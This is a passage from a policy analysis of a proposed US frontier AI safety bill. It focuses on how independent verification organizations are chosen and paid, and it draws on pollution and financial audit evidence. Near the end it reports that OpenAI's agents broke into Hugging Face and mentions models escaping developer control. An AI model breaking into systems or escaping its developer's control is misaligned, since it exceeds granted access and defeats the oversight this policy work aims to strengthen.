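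IVOs would apply the benchmark first, using methods that Commerce approved when it licensed the IVOs. Much of the evidence would come from the developer, including its forecasts of the model's benefits, which it has an incentive to exaggerate. Commerce would apply the benchmark itself when deciding whether an IVO had wrongly approved a model. Emergency orders use a separate test of imminent risk, so Commerce could suspend a model even if its benefits were large.

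The Food and Drug Administration also weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but it makes the decision itself. It can rely on trials with thousands of patients, and the person who takes the drug usually gets the benefit as well as the side effects. Nobody has trial data on AI catastrophes, and most of the people at risk may never use the model. In the example, one competent IVO could estimate a 1 percent chance of disaster and pass the model, while another could estimate 6 percent and fail it.

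Nuclear regulators instead set goals for the risk itself. Under a 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying quickly in an accident. A similar limit for AI would prevent companies from using large benefits to excuse large dangers. Someone would still have to estimate the danger, though, and engineers understand how a reactor fails much better than how a frontier model might.

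### Auditors who depend on their clients

When two IVOs could reasonably disagree, a developer has a strong incentive to hire the more lenient one. The July bill lets each developer choose its own IVO. For the yearly compliance audits, it bans both payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between auditor and client. Those rules prevent an open bribe, but a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different IVO the next year.

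The threat is greater in a small market. Khan estimates that there are about five frontier developers, so an IVO might have only one or two clients. A lost client would be hard to replace, and because the bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, they could find it hard to earn money from the same companies in other ways.

Licensing is the bill's main remedy. Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The July bill added a good exception that lets the IVO keep its license if it reported the deficiency and recommended an adequate fix, but the company ignored the recommendation. This gives IVOs a way to protect themselves by reporting problems. The June draft had no such exception, so an honest IVO could have lost its license because its client refused to act.

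But the threat of losing its license only influences an IVO if someone is likely to notice when it misses a problem. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $20 million a year, and a harsh report has a 30 percent chance of driving one away. The IVO's expected loss from reporting a problem honestly is then $6 million a year. If it hides the problem, it could lose its license and the full $40 million a year, but the expected loss from hiding is greater only if the chance of discovery is above 15 percent. The chance is probably far lower if only a catastrophe would reveal the problem.

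Lawsuits could add to the pressure, but the June draft would have protected IVOs from almost all of them. Victims of a catastrophe could have sued an IVO only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have needed clear and convincing evidence. The drafters presumably thought nobody would agree to assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. Trahan's summary of the July bill mentions no such immunity. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, since it would keep IVOs in business while still making them pay damages for carelessness.

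Fathom expects competing verifiers to keep improving their methods, whereas a single government test might not improve. However, competition helps only if customers want accuracy. Researchers studying car emissions tests in New York State found that garages with more local competitors were more lenient, because drivers could go to a garage that would pass them. AI developers have some reason to want an honest assessment, since a disaster would hurt them badly, but they would bear only part of the harm.

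### Evidence from pollution audits

The best evidence on assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013.

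About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent technicians to repeat some measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. More importantly, the factories also cut their pollution, which shows that honest reports changed what companies did. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people.

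The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Technicians could also measure the pollutant again with the same equipment, but if a second IVO disagreed with the first about the chance of a catastrophe, that would not prove that either had lied.

Financial auditing shows how far supervision can go when regulators don't assign auditors to companies. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. In the board's 2023 inspections, staff found serious deficiencies in close to half of the audits they reviewed, although they chose many of those audits because they expected problems. Supervision can uncover bad audits, but it has not eliminated them in more than twenty years.

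Industries can also block assignment. In 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, after agencies paid by the sellers had given high ratings to bad mortgage investments. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up an assignment system. If Congress wants assigned IVOs, it should write the assignment into the statute rather than leave it to Commerce.

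### Assigning auditors to AI developers

Commerce could collect a fee from each very large developer, assign it a licensed IVO by lottery for two or three years, and pay the IVO from the fees. The IVO in the earlier example could then write a harsh report without risking its income, because the client could not dismiss it. A lottery would also make it harder for a hostile administration to send a severe auditor to a company it disliked.

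Random assignment works less well when there are few IVOs, particularly if one specializes in biological weapons and another in cyberattacks. But the July bill lets an IVO subcontract part of its work to specialists while remaining responsible for all of it, so every developer could still get the right expertise. Developers will worry about giving strangers access to their secrets, but they would face this problem with any serious auditor, and the bill already lets them set reasonable security rules.

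Commerce could also copy the repeated measurements, at least for the repeatable parts of an assessment. A second team could run the same tests on the same model and check whether the filters failed as often as the first IVO reported. The June draft similarly let the director of CAISI require an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. In the numerical example, checking one assessment in four would make hiding a problem more expensive than reporting it, if the second team reliably found what the first had hidden.

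Government assessments, which Khan raises as an alternative, would remove the payment problem entirely but depend on CAISI's staffing and its political superiors. Assigned private auditors seem a reasonable compromise because they would write their reports even if officials did not want them written.

### What supporters and critics want changed

Many critics of the June draft objected to the preemption clause far more than to the audits. Roll Call reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify overriding state laws. The Democratic co-chairs of the House AI commission rejected the draft even as a starting point for talks. The June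 draft had no emergency orders, so these judgments may not apply to the July bill.

Some supporters also want the July bill to go further. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the bill, asked for new language on containing AI systems. This would be a useful addition because most of the bill covers what a company must write down and let others inspect, rather than what it must do.

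Industry has no single position. Two technology trade groups supported the June draft, but the Washington Examiner found that some industry groups opposed it. In September, Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, saw support for disclosure and outside audits among both the large developers and safety advocates. It is easier for companies to agree to an audit than to agree to obey the auditor, and they differ more about whether to obey.

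Anthropic has taken two positions on this. In October it circulated a draft bill that would also use outside evaluators and require them to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators if the amount did not depend on the result. But Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would cover only dangers involving a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, while the July bill also covers chemical and nuclear weapons and serious crimes by unsupervised models. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

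Anthropic's approach is better in two respects. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft protects whistleblowers. The framework behind it also applies to any developer of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, so having no revenue would not exempt a lab that spent that much.

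On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a much more demanding outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed independent tests backed by government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. Such thresholds could close the gap in the July bill, because a company would have to fix a known deficiency before continuing development. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

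A second bipartisan group in the House is working on a bill. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November. It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name. Beyer also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write and advance AI bills. An outline is easier to change than a finished bill, so the three members still have a good chance to have the government assign the auditors and to give someone the power to order repairs before a danger becomes an emergency.
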